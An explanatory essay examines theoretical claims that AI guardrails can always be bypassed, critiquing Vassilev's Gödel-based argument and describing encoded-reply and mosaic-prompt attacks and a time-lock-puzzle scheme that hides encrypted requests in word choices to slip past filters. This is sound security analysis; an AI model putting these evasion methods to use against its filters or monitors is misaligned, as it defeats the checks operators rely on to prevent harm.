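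### Vassilev's argument from Gödel's theorem

According to NIST, a paper by Apostol Vassilev, one of its scientists, proves the much broader claim that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. NIST announced the paper's publication in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in June 2026. The trade press repeated the claim under headlines such as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

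In the preprint, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A million repetitions of the letter "a" need only a very short program, while a million random letters usually need one about as long as the text. The argument has four steps:

1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless words.
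2. Choose a large number n. There are finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one text, so some blocked prompts have no program that short.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this about one of them. A search program could then go through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. The search program needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is one million, the total is about 10,020 bits. This short program would print a text that supposedly has no program of a million bits or fewer, which is a contradiction.

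The argument shows that the checker can never prove that a prompt has no short program, even though this is true of infinitely many prompts. Having no short program is different from being harmful, and the policy already blocks every prompt in the argument. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy, but the proof never produces a harmful prompt that gets through.

Simple counterexamples show the gap. A filter that blocks every message is a finite guardrail that no prompt can get past. Amer and colleagues exclude this case by also requiring the guard to pass permitted texts, but Vassilev's theorem lacks that condition. A rule that blocks every message containing "ibuprofen" likewise enforces its policy perfectly, even if no one can prove which of those messages lack short programs. A guard can act without proof of harm by blocking whatever it cannot show to be harmless, though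 this causes more false alarms.

Vassilev's extension to models with limited prompt lengths has a further flaw. One case in the proof assumes that every blocked prompt has a short program. In that case, the checker fails to prove a false statement, so its failure does not reveal an unprovable truth. With a length limit, a list of all the forbidden prompts would again be a perfect filter, though an impossibly long one.

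The step from Gödel's theorem to guardrails is therefore an analogy. Vassilev's conclusion may still be true of every useful guardrail on today's models, but its support comes from measured failures and from the ambiguity of language, which the preprint also discusses. Other impossibility results have similar problems. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveyed such theorems and found that some were too specific or had implicit assumptions that limited their use.

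Vassilev's practical advice would be sound even without the theorem. NIST's summary says that red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, should constantly search for new adversarial prompts. Developers should update the guardrails against each one, and operators should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The shop could add every successful attack to its tests, cap the refunds its assistant can make and keep a way to cancel them.

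### Encoded replies and harmless pieces

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had already applied Rice's theorem to model outputs that describe programs. Its second result, which also covers outputs of limited length, concerns a filter that sees only the model's reply and judges it by its meaning.

The result assumes that the model can encode its answer with any reversible code the user specifies. It also assumes that an encoded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the user can decode it, and that the filter does not know which codes the user has. Under these assumptions, the filter must forbid either every reply or none.

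Suppose the policy permits "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday" and forbids a recipe for poison. Some reversible code turns the recipe into the sentence about the parcel. The user may have asked the model to apply that code, so the filter would have to forbid the sentence as well. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted reply.

A user whose code pairs that sentence with the recipe already has the recipe, so this is less alarming than it sounds. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually don't know the answer in advance and would need a general method, such as encryption. They add that a model may misapply a code unless it has a tool for running programs. A shop could also block replies that don't look like ordinary prose, though this would miss a code hidden in ordinary sentences.

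The result is consistent with the existence of exact guards for outputs of limited length, because those guards enforce a fixed set of forbidden texts, while here whether a text is forbidden depends on what its recipient can decode. The proof also doesn't cover a filter that sees the user's instructions together with the reply, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

Users can also build forbidden content from permitted parts, using what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts. For example, someone could ask for several ordinary pieces of code in separate conversations and combine them into malware. In the extreme case, the user needs only two permitted replies, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. At eight bits per character, the model could reveal a 1,000-character text in 8,000 replies. That attack works only if no input check blocks the instructions for this encoding. Mosaic prompts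 also require the user to know how the parts fit together.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring in addition to classifiers.

### A filter weaker than the model

Decidability does not depend on running time, but a guard usually has to answer quickly and use much less computation than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that these constraints can put a filter at a disadvantage.

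Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. The setter multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solver squares r, keeps the remainder after division by n, and repeats this t times, to find

r^(2^t) mod n.

The setter, who knows p and q, can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, let p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Then n is 77, and 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 60. The answer is 2^4 = 16, which the solver would reach only after ten squarings. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that if the primes are large enough, nobody without p and q can avoid doing the squarings one after another, even with many processors.

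An attacker can use the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The encrypted bits look random to a filter that can't solve the puzzle in time. The attacker then generates an innocent-looking message, using these bits in place of the random numbers that a text generator normally uses to choose words. For instance, if "parcel" and "order" are equally likely as the next word, a 0 could select "parcel" and a 1 "order". The model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter can also recover the bits, but it doesn't have enough time to decrypt them.

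The theorem applies to every source of innocent prompts that is varied enough to hide the bits. For each source, there is an attacker whose messages take about as long to write as innocent ones, and a model that follows the hidden requests but almost always behaves normally on innocent prompts. If the puzzle takes t steps, no filter that takes far fewer than t^ε steps can reliably tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the puzzle took a million steps, filters limited to well under a thousand steps would fail. The theorem may therefore not cover a filter that is only slightly faster than the model.

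Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof is contrived. Unlike that model, the shop's model does not search customers' word choices for hidden puzzles. The theorem shows that no method of building fast filters from outside the model can work for every possible model, but it does not show that such filters fail on any existing model. A small guard would face a more ordinary form of the same disadvantage if the large model it protects could read a cipher or a rare language that the guard could not.

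The paper also proves that an output filter can fail even if it has more computing time than the model. The proof requires an artificial model and an artificial standard of harm, under which an output is harmful only because of a puzzle hidden inside it. Ball and colleagues note that output filtering is easy where harm is easy to recognise, so the result does not affect a filter that checks for card numbers.

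Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. Their conclusion goes further than their theorems, which prove only that some models defeat such filters. The proofs do not rule out a check, such as Anthropic's probe, that uses the model's internal calculations. Such a check could use results that an outside filter has no time to compute, but it might still miss the harm.

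### The cost of finding a successful prompt

A proof that a successful prompt exists does not show how much it costs to find one. Suppose each attempt costs c and gets past the guard with an independent probability q. The attacker then needs 1/q attempts on average, at an average total cost of c/q. If an attempt costs one cent, beating a guard with q = 5% costs 20 cents on average, which almost anyone can afford. Beating a guard with q = 1 in 10 million costs $100,000 on average, which many attackers cannot afford, even though a successful prompt exists.

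Attackers can share the cost of a prompt that works for all of them. If 100,000 people split the cost of the $100,000 prompt, each pays a dollar. The value of a prompt therefore depends on how many requests and systems it works for and how long developers take to block it. Vassilev's advice to keep updating makes sense for this reason, since his stated aim is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can spend. Of the results in this section, only those of Ball and colleagues establish that an attack can require few resources, and they do so only for models designed to be vulnerable to it.

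### The policy enforced and the policy meant

An operator can often replace an unclear policy with one that a program can enforce exactly. If the shop's policy were to block every reply that names a medicine on a list, a program could enforce it without error. But the policy itself would miss some medical advice and block some harmless replies, as other word lists do.

Blocking more does not always make people safer. The same list would block a warning not to take two medicines together. Amer and colleagues argue that a safety assessment must count harm from withheld information as well as harm from what gets through.

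They recommend that policies about an output's meaning or effect set a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker, instead of banning the output outright. Their theorem alone does not require this for real models, because those models' outputs have a length limit, but the measured error rates of today's guards make it sensible. The shop could guarantee that its payment tool never refunds more than $100 on an order without a manager's approval, but for medical advice it could only publish how much of it the guard missed in a particular test and how many harmless replies the guard blocked.
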